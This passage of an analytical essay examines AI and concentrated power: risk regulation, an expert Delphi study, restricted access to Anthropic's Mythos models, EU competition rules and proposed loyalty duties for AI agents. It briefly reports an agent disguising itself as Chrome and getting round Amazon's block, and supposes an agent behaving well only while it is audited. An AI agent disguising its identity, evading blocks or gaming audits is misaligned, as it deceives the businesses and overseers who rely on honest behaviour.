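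That finding also shows a problem with defining legitimacy as a belief. Legal procedures may make people more willing to accept censorship without making the censorship right. And if legitimacy is only a belief, a regulator can measure it with a survey and treat public distrust as one more risk. The argument shows a limit in principle to risk regulation only if legitimacy means actually having the right to exercise power, whatever people believe. An elected parliament can authorise a company to do something by passing a risk law, but the authority comes from the parliament's mandate, not from a low estimate of harm.

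### Is AI itself a fourth power?

These arguments all assume that people hold the power, through companies or governments. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. A system qualifies if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily avoid it. One example is a system that decides when a bank should freeze an account.

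They compare such systems to companies, which the law treats as actors because people already had to bargain with them and hold them responsible. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or should have the rights of a person. In their view, lawmakers who regard AI only as a product notice the risks of each use but miss how it changes who has power over whom.

This risks making the people in charge harder to see. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to assign grades to school leavers whose exams it had cancelled. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools. They stress that an algorithm cannot explain itself, apologise or promise to do better. But officials had chosen this one, and the government could do all of those things. The government also went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry, which suggests that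 the algorithm had little power of its own.

The paper concedes much of this. It describes AI's legitimacy as derived entirely from the people and institutions that design, use and rely on it, and it leaves open who should be accountable when AI does harm. Its list of checks on AI includes a company's ability to own it, control its training data and limit what it can do. An actor that someone else owns and can restrict at will looks more like an instrument of the second or third power than a fourth power.

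The idea of risk fits better when nobody is really in control. OpenAI did not intend its agents to visit government websites as they did, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, AI systems could gain influence that no person effectively directs. But when a chatbot's maker can rewrite its instructions in minutes, a regulator would learn more by asking who can make those changes.

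### The case for extending the risk approach

Supporters of risk-focused regulation can accept many of these criticisms and still want to keep the method. They would add concentrated power to the list of risks and assess it properly. An outside regulator might record the following about Harbour:

| Stage | What the regulator records |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A larger company buys Harbour and closes every account |
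| Severity | 1,000 businesses lose their booking system, at a cost of £50 million |
| Warning signs | Customers need longer to switch, fewer have a second supplier, and fewer people at Harbour must approve a closure |
| Trigger for review | More than half of the customers could not move within 30 days |

The regulator would not have to guess when somebody might buy Harbour, because the warning signs and the trigger describe the company's position, which outsiders can check. They would stay the same even if its owner promised to behave well. This largely answers the objection about unused power.

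Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are among the critics of risk tiers, but they recommend something quite similar. They want governments to monitor how power shifts between their four actors and to intervene when a shift passes a threshold. The threshold might be a level on a market concentration index, or a sign that the usual checks have stopped working. Those affected could also report failing checks, which would help with problems that an index missed.

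This approach also has a practical argument in its favour. Regulators already have staff, reports and legal duties organised around risk. A new law on power might take years to pass, and powerful companies would lobby against it. If concentration of power were listed with biological weapons among the risks every provider must assess, companies would at least have to write down what they knew about it.

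### What 272 experts thought

The largest recent attempt to rate concentrated power as a risk is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

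The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

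Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, the fourth highest, though only 0.02 points behind the top three. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, with a confidence interval from about 12 to 25 per cent. With pragmatic measures, their estimate fell to 11 per cent. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of them, at 26.8 per cent.

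The study shows that experts can place power on the same scale as other dangers and that many of them rank it very high. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many existing risk management frameworks. By the experts' estimates, concentrated power would therefore still require action after the obvious precautions.

It is less clear what the experts were rating, because the category's full name, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", combined control with inequality. One expert justified a "severe" rating by arguing that large companies could squeeze out promising start-ups, whose investors and lenders might lose between $100 million and $10 billion. That harm is real and fits the scale, but it is a financial loss to investors. The businesses that depend on Harbour could have lost no money, so they would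 barely register on the scale.

The scale also puts very different outcomes on the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. These judgements are sensible, but Wagner warned that judgements of this kind could be mistaken for science.

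Most of the experts expected substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, more than about any lesser outcome. They could look at past losses from cybercrime, but there is no record of earlier AI-driven concentrations of power. Some had volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be unusually worried. They were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and earlier research has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best forecasters do. Like the estimates of future coups, the 18 per cent figure summarises what informed people believe.

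One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues thought power centralisation might be the hardest risk to shift, because the organisations that build AI often gain the most from it, which strengthens their position further. The experts also judged ordinary AI users to be extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, and rated the companies that supply computing power as the least vulnerable to AI risks overall. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards built into a model cannot solve problems caused by the structure of the market. Although their study treats power as a risk, they think these problems belong to competition policy, labour protections and government oversight of companies, which are outside the usual AI safety toolkit.

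### Banks that are too big to fail

Financial regulators have already extended a risk method in this direction. In 2008 governments rescued several large banks because their collapse would have brought down others. Since then, regulators have identified about thirty banks worldwide whose failure would do exceptional damage. They score each bank on its size, its connections with other institutions, its complexity, its activity across borders and how hard it would be to replace, giving each factor equal weight. A bank with a high score must fund itself with extra capital, usually between 1 and 3.5 per cent of its assets, adjusted for risk. It must also plan how it could fail without a public rescue.

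A regulator can apply these rules to a well-run bank that has never broken the law. The score depends on the bank's position among other institutions, so the bank can lower it by shrinking or becoming easier to replace, but not by promising to behave. This is good evidence that risk regulation can look beyond individual products and act before harm occurs. A similar score for AI providers could measure how many essential services rely on one model and how quickly they could switch to another.

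The score would be harder to design for AI than for finance. Carey notes that systemic risk in finance means failures that spread from one institution to another, and regulators have well-documented crises to learn from. Systemic risk in AI also includes models' effects on society, such as weakening democracy. Those effects are more speculative and harder to trace, so regulators would have less evidence for weighting each part of the score.

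Bank regulators also worry mainly about failure. Extra capital absorbs losses, and a bank with enough capital can be very large and influential without troubling regulators. Some of Harbour's risks are similar. It might go bankrupt and leave 1,000 businesses without bookings, and a plan for moving them to another supplier would help. But Harbour could stay profitable for decades, keep every account open and never hear a customer's appeal. A reserve fund wouldn't help those customers, because it would pay out only if something went wrong.

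## Can rules meant to reduce risk make the imbalance larger?

Many safety rules burden small companies more than large ones, because companies must run much the same tests and write much the same reports regardless of their income, and large companies can pay for this more easily. By contrast, the largest banks must hold the most extra capital, so that rule places the greatest burden on the most powerful institutions. Safety rules can also leave a dangerous model under the control of the company that built it, and officials may need that company's help to understand the danger.

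### The same bill for a small company

Suppose a new AI law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance. A company with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 per cent, probably more than its profit, and might close or sell itself to the larger one. If compliance cost both companies 0.05 per cent of revenue instead, the smaller one would pay $10,000.

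Forecast compliance costs for the EU's AI Act are much lower than $5 million. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a provider of high-risk AI with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A set-up cost of €330,000 is less than 2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company earning €20 million, but about two thirds for a start-up earning €500,000. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the actual costs aren't known.

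The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, provides better evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted in advertising.

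GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI law because it applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including someone who builds an app over a weekend. The strictest AI rules cover far fewer companies. The EU's Code of Practice was meant for about 5 to 15 providers, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Spending $5 million on compliance would add only 0.01 per cent to the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing power in 2026, so compliance costs can't explain why so few companies build frontier models.

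These rules could matter more for companies that sell hiring or lending software, where a start-up may face many of the same duties as Microsoft. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that skilled staff move to organisations that can handle compliance, while investors favour applications that regulators treat leniently. This is plausible, but Paz presents it as a general feature of complex systems and doesn't measure it in AI companies.

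### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

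Anthropic feared that criminals or hostile states with the same ability would make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive. It wanted the organisations that maintain important software to repair it before that happened. It couldn't just add safeguards and release the model, because defenders and attackers can both ask it to find flaws. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

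Access to Mythos models changed several times over the following months. Prices are per million tokens, first for the text a user sends and then for the text the model produces.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Up to $100 million in free use, then $25 and $125 |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations | New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
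| 9 June | Everyone could use Fable 5; a small group could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards | $10 and $50 |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from both models, and later let a few American security firms use Mythos 5 | The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, with conditions |
| 6 October | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic vetted applicants |
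| 9 November | Everyone could use Fable 5.2; vetted security and life sciences organisations could use Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 |

The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic had a good safety reason to choose them, since billions of people use their software and hardware. It applied similar reasoning in June, estimating that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But any company this important is already powerful, so choosing partners this way gives new abilities mainly to powerful organisations.

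It could also have distorted competition. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A small competitor that Anthropic left out would have had to work without the model, perhaps until it could apply in October. Open-source maintainers could apply from the start, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) told Amazon's cloud customers that their account team would contact those on the list. Nobody has shown that the partners won customers as a result, and six months may be too short for that.

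People without access to Mythos benefited too. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and everyone who uses the repaired software is safer. By contrast, a model that helps its owners win a negotiation benefits them at the other side's expense.

Outsiders can't fully check who has had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that some were in countries friendly to the United States, including Japan, India and France. A hospital in a country outside that group could benefit from repaired software but might be unable to use the model to search its own systems.

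Customers who are given access to Mythos must accept some oversight. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's side. A security firm without an exemption must leave Anthropic a record when it uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in a client's network.

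### When the state wants the model too

The US government used Anthropic's Mythos model and also had a say in who else could use it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes a dispute in the spring, when Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. White House officials worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was among the users.

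Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The worry about misuse was reasonable, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The objection about computing power had little to do with public safety. Acting on it would have made a useful tool easier for the government to use by keeping it from companies that wanted to protect themselves.

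By June the government had more influence over access. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department can reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though Sam Altman said the process wasn't optimal.

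An executive order that month set up a voluntary system for such cases. Developers can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order creates no licensing requirement. But the law firm Fenwick warns in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that early access could be a competitive advantage, and that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are still undefined. A company that depends on officials' goodwill to be a trusted partner has a reason not to criticise them.

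### Models and discoveries that stay inside

A developer can also keep a model to itself. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models needed. Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that a more capable model without matching safeguards would be more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

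Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how carefully people build it. He opposes stopping development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get ahead, but he wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely.

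If Anthropic withheld a model from customers but used it freely itself, the gap between the company and everyone else would widen. It might use the model to build a better one, which is how Cotra thinks a single company could pull far ahead. Limits on internal use narrow the gap. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). At the tenfold research speed in Cotra's example, 14 days would equal 140 days of ordinary progress.

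However, Anthropic chose these limits and can drop them. It has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to what an employee has. These evaluators could make it harder for Anthropic to drop the limits secretly, but they can't force it to keep them. The pause also doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news.

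A discovery can give its holder power even if nobody else uses the model that made it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

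The companies have strong reasons not to publish an attack before people can replace the affected systems, since doing so would help thieves and spies. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses. They also argue that looking for flaws early gives defenders time, and that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if American laboratories stopped. Both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

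Everyone else can take the same precaution without knowing the details, which limits the harm from secrecy. But a bank has to decide how urgently to spend money on new encryption without seeing the evidence, while two companies and one government know much more about what is vulnerable. That government includes the NSA, which could use some of these weaknesses for spying. Nothing suggests that it has exploited them, but people outside the United States have to trust that it won't. Publishing the details once most systems have switched to the new encryption would reduce this imbalance.

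### Who advises the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an official who learns about AI mainly from developers may adopt their view of which dangers matter and not think to ask about the others.

The AI Now Institute thinks this has already happened. It points out that the American and British AI safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, and that most safety work was voluntary and led by industry. It also argues that attention to possible future catastrophes distracted policymakers from existing harms and from the companies' control over AI.

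This shows dependence more clearly than capture. A safety institute can hardly test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. Showing capture would require a decision that officials would have made differently with independent advice. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 doesn't look like capture either, since the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, opposed its plan for Mythos and cut off its foreign customers. But the government now also relies on Anthropic to report malicious activity, and would struggle to notice what the company missed.

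Officials could rely on their own experts instead. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the June executive order lets the NSA's director, rather than a civilian body, make the final decision on which models the order covers. The NSA knows a lot about hacking and needs less help from companies. However, an agency that uses these models for its own work may have reasons to keep them scarce, and the NSA has no particular expertise in whether small businesses depend too much on one supplier.

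A more cynical theory is that large companies ask for regulation to keep smaller rivals out. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha calls this a familiar reaction to Amodei's warnings but rejects it, believing that Amodei feels a genuine duty to describe what he sees coming. Ojha may be right, but a sincere executive can still propose a rule that only large companies can afford to follow.

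The AI Now Institute's evidence fits the theory less well. In 2023 Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, by the institute's account, OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while adding that the company wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

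SB 1047 applied mainly to large companies, so it wouldn't have kept many small rivals out of the market. Their opposition to it shows that they resist rules that constrain them, but they might still welcome rules that limit competition by mostly burdening others. The institute also criticises a later California bill, SB 813, which would let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits. A bill like that could make established companies appear regulated while protecting them from lawsuits by people they harm.

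*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a way to block the training or release of models whose abilities outpace their safeguards. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing broad limits on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single federal law and immunity from lawsuits. His plan could still entrench the leading companies if a new company had to pay for licensed testers before it had any customers. Much would depend on who paid for the testing and how large a developer had to be before the rules applied.

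### Restriction or resilience?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments shouldn't try to limit who has powerful AI, an approach they call non-proliferation, after the term from nuclear weapons policy. They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as more people learn to build capable models. In the meantime, they say, the limits concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure, where one theft or mistake could affect everyone.

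Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can check for suspicious links and warn the recipient. They also want defenders to have good AI and companies to report incidents. They think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That would leave time to build defences.

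Supporters of restriction reply that some abilities are too dangerous to spread before defences exist. A hospital may take months to install a security update, while an attacker can try a new model immediately. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws within weeks, which makes it harder to rely on slow adoption for protection in cybersecurity. Supporters also argue that a public release gives these abilities to every careless or malicious user at once, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

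Both sides make claims that people could check.

| What to find out | Favours restriction if | Favours wide access if |
|---|---|---|
| How soon other developers catch up | Defenders can repair most flaws first | Rivals catch up before the repairs |
| Whom the ability helps | Attackers gain more than defenders | Defenders gain at least as much |
| Whether safeguards on public models work | Attackers can get around them | They stop most serious misuse |
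| What happens to excluded companies | They get access before losing many customers | Selected partners build a lasting lead |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If defenders could repair 1,000 flaws a month, repairing 10,000 would take ten months. They would finish in time if rivals needed a year to catch up, but would have 4,000 left if rivals needed six months. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. More money for repairs could therefore help more than a longer restriction, and both sides should want it.

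The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that when a request looks risky, a weaker model answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, though some of those requests were harmless. The government still found weaknesses serious enough to restrict the model three days after the release, and by November Anthropic had decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for newer models.

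Even so, safeguards make the choice less stark than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger protections on Fable 5.2, the public version. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, so the protections limit most scientists very little. They limit a biologist much more if the classifier flags the work as dangerous, and that biologist has to apply to Anthropic for the full version.

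## Which measures limit the power itself, and do they work?

A biologist who applies for the full version of Mythos has to accept Anthropic's decision. A rival with an equally good model would change that, and so would a law requiring Anthropic to treat all qualified applicants alike, but better safety tests would not. Competition and laws of this kind change what a powerful party can do, or how easily others can leave it, even if nobody expects it to cause harm.

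The oldest measures for limiting concentrated power come from competition law, and the EU has added newer rules for the largest platforms. American courts have only begun to decide whether people may use their own AI agents in online shops. Most safeguards against an AI-enabled coup are still proposals.

### Mergers and abuse of dominance

Competition authorities can stop a company from buying its rivals, and the concentration index gives them a quick first test. If two companies with market shares a and b merge, the index rises by:

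(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Based on market shares in May 2026, a merger of Google and Anthropic would raise the index for AI assistants by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 571 points. Under the US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition when it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, so Google could expect them to challenge the deal.

Buying a smaller stake is easier. *Amazon Seeks to Assert Control over Which AI Agents Can Shop Online* (FitzGerald, 2026) puts Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 per cent and Microsoft's in OpenAI at 27 per cent. Neither stake changes the index, although Google also rents computing power to Anthropic. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* accepts that such partnerships may neutralise a future rival, but points out that they also give young companies the money and computing power to compete.

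The index is also a poor guide when a company buys a customer instead of a rival. SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor joined a model developer to a company that needs models, which adds little to the index in either market, but the deal led OpenAI to stop supplying Cursor. Merger control also does nothing about power that a company gains by making a popular product, as OpenAI mostly did.

Competition law also forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by shutting out rivals. The European Commission used this law when Meta barred other companies' assistants from WhatsApp. It opened its investigation in December 2025, sent Meta further charges in April 2026 and ordered it to restore access in June, about five months after the ban began. The order came through an emergency procedure, and the full investigation takes longer. A start-up that reaches most of its users through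 WhatsApp could go bankrupt in the meantime. But the Commission could act without a new law about AI assistants on messaging services.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA) because antitrust cases take so long. It sets rules in advance for gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company dominates a market or that its conduct caused harm. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 of their services. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. Among other things, it must let users remove preinstalled apps and take their data elsewhere, and it must ask before combining their personal data across its services.

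The Act largely avoids imposing the same compliance costs on small and large companies. Only gatekeepers have to comply, so a start-up pays nothing, as the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) points out. The review also lists early results. Smaller browsers have gained users because phones now offer people a choice of browser, and more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built services on the right to transfer data. Other messaging services can now connect to WhatsApp.

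The Commission was evaluating its own work, though. According to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026), the tech industry accused it of ignoring harm to consumers, businesses and Europe's competitiveness. Enforcement has also been slow. Two years after most of the duties began to apply, four of seven investigations into possible breaches were still open. Two had led to fines, and one had closed after Apple changed its practices.

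On 28 April 2026 the European Commission decided that the Digital Markets Act did not need amending. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes that generative AI therefore stays off the list of covered services for now. The Act still applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a listed service. Virtual assistants are also on the list, and the Commission will assess whether some AI services belong in that category.

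Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper at the time of the review. ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, had no duties under the Act, while its smaller rival Gemini had some wherever Google had built it into Android or Search. According to ICLE, this is hard to fix by interpretation alone, because the Commission can designate a company before its position is secure, but only for a type of service already on the Act's list.

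*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* describes how the Act could do more about companies that control phones. A gatekeeper must let people uninstall its agent unless the phone can't work without it, and must give other companies' agents the same access to the phone's hardware and software as its own. If the Commission designates the gatekeeper's agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the gatekeeper must also show users a list of alternatives. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services on Android, and how it must share anonymised search data with competitors, including providers of chatbots that search the web.

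These duties wouldn't make an agent easy to leave. The Act lets people take their Amazon purchase history to another service, but not necessarily what an agent has inferred from it. Demand for them may be limited too. When the Commission considered making social networks connect to each other, its contractor found little interest among users or businesses.

Ownership is most concentrated in computing power, where the Commission has not yet used the Act. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud computing. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission may make targeted changes to those duties.

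### Will agents repeat the history of platforms?

The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, published two reports on AI agents in 2026. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises the first, by Sally Hubbard. She argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products that already dominate their markets, and that these companies answer to shareholders instead of users.

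Colville (2026) introduces the second report, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. The report warns that one or a few agents could become the route to most shops, news and services. The agents' owners could then charge sellers high commissions, set prices according to what each person will pay, or use people's dependence for political coercion. By Colville's count, Google's assistant draws on 29 of the company's own products and Microsoft's on 18, and a start-up can't offer anything similar.

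ICLE again objects that regulators expect AI to follow the path of earlier platforms. It also fears that legislators would have to guess how the AI business will develop. The DMA supports this concern, since the Commission proposed it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Some of ICLE's evidence is weaker than it looks. ICLE says that Meta does not appear to have invested as heavily as the most successful newcomers, but by Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's AI lab was using not much less computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Large companies that were slow to produce a popular model may still produce one.

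Colville and ICLE disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Colville accepts that the dangers are smaller if people can easily switch agents. ICLE accepts that agents may become gateways that the DMA doesn't cover, and that waiting too long could let their owners become entrenched. They differ mainly over how likely a few companies are to dominate the market, which nobody can know yet.

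Hubbard's main proposals would make sense with three agents on the market or with thirty. She wants agents to owe duties to their users, and independent auditors to check the agents. With competition alone, a disloyal agent might not lose users, since the participants in Project Deal barely noticed when they had a weaker one. The drawback is that, unlike the DMA, a duty on every agent would also apply to small developers.

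### Equal treatment for businesses that build on a model

Neutrality rules would stop a model's provider from using its position against customers who compete with it. Ramzanali and Wheeler want American lawmakers to ban unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A provider could not cut off customers for competing with it, or use their data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare this to older rules for railways and telephone companies. *AI Neutrality* (2026) makes a similar proposal, modelled on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should treat all internet traffic alike.

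The Windsurf case shows how such a rule might work and where it would be hard to apply. If Anthropic were 10 per cent short of computing power, it could cut every coding company's supply by 10 per cent, provided that its own product, Claude Code, took the same cut, but it could not make Windsurf bear the whole shortage. However, Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's supply, the shortage and OpenAI's expected purchase, and an investigator would have had to work out how much each mattered. An outsider would find it even harder to judge OpenAI's reason for leaving Cursor, which was that SpaceX might not respect its terms of service.

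Safety further complicates the neutrality rule. Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, and a strict rule would forbid this as discrimination. A broad safety exception, however, would let a provider exclude any competitor by calling it a security risk. FitzGerald addresses a similar problem in online shopping by suggesting that a neutral body certify agents as secure. Such a body could also decide who qualifies for a restricted model, though someone would have to pay for it and keep it independent.

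Even with fair treatment, start-ups would rent from the same few owners. Governments could build computing centres for researchers and small companies, and several already fund modest ones. A public centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have about 1 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It could test models or adapt open-weight ones, but not train a rival to ChatGPT. A government that paid for a much larger centre would also decide who could use it, which would do little to reassure people who fear governments more than companies.

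### A duty to be loyal

Lawyers and estate agents have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to put their clients' interests first. The Open Markets Institute wants this duty to cover AI agents that do the same kind of work. If Alice's agent owed her this duty, its provider could not secretly take a commission on her washing machine while a shop across town sold a similar one for less. It would have to give up the commission, or tell Alice about it and get her agreement.

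Hubbard's weaker alternative is disclosure, meaning that users should at least know when an agent works for a company. This costs less and is easier to pass into law, but Alice would learn only that the seller had paid the platform. She still wouldn't know about the cheaper machine unless she looked for alternatives herself, and people use shopping agents to avoid that work.

A duty of loyalty is only useful if someone can detect a breach. An auditor could send an agent 1,000 requests, each with a choice between two equally good products, and decide at random which seller pays a commission. A loyal agent would pick the paying seller about 500 times. If the agent picked that seller 600 times, the odds of this happening by chance would be far below one in a million, even if no single purchase looked suspicious. But real products are rarely equally good, and a provider might recognise the test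 and behave well while it lasted.

An AI agent's loyalty to its user also needs limits, or a landlord's agent could contest every tenant's deposit. Human lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients, and an AI agent would need some equivalent.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Even a loyal agent can't buy from a shop that refuses to deal with it. The main test of whether shops can refuse is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser and that Perplexity had refused to identify it as an agent. Amazon blocked it, and FitzGerald reports that Perplexity got round the block within 24 hours.

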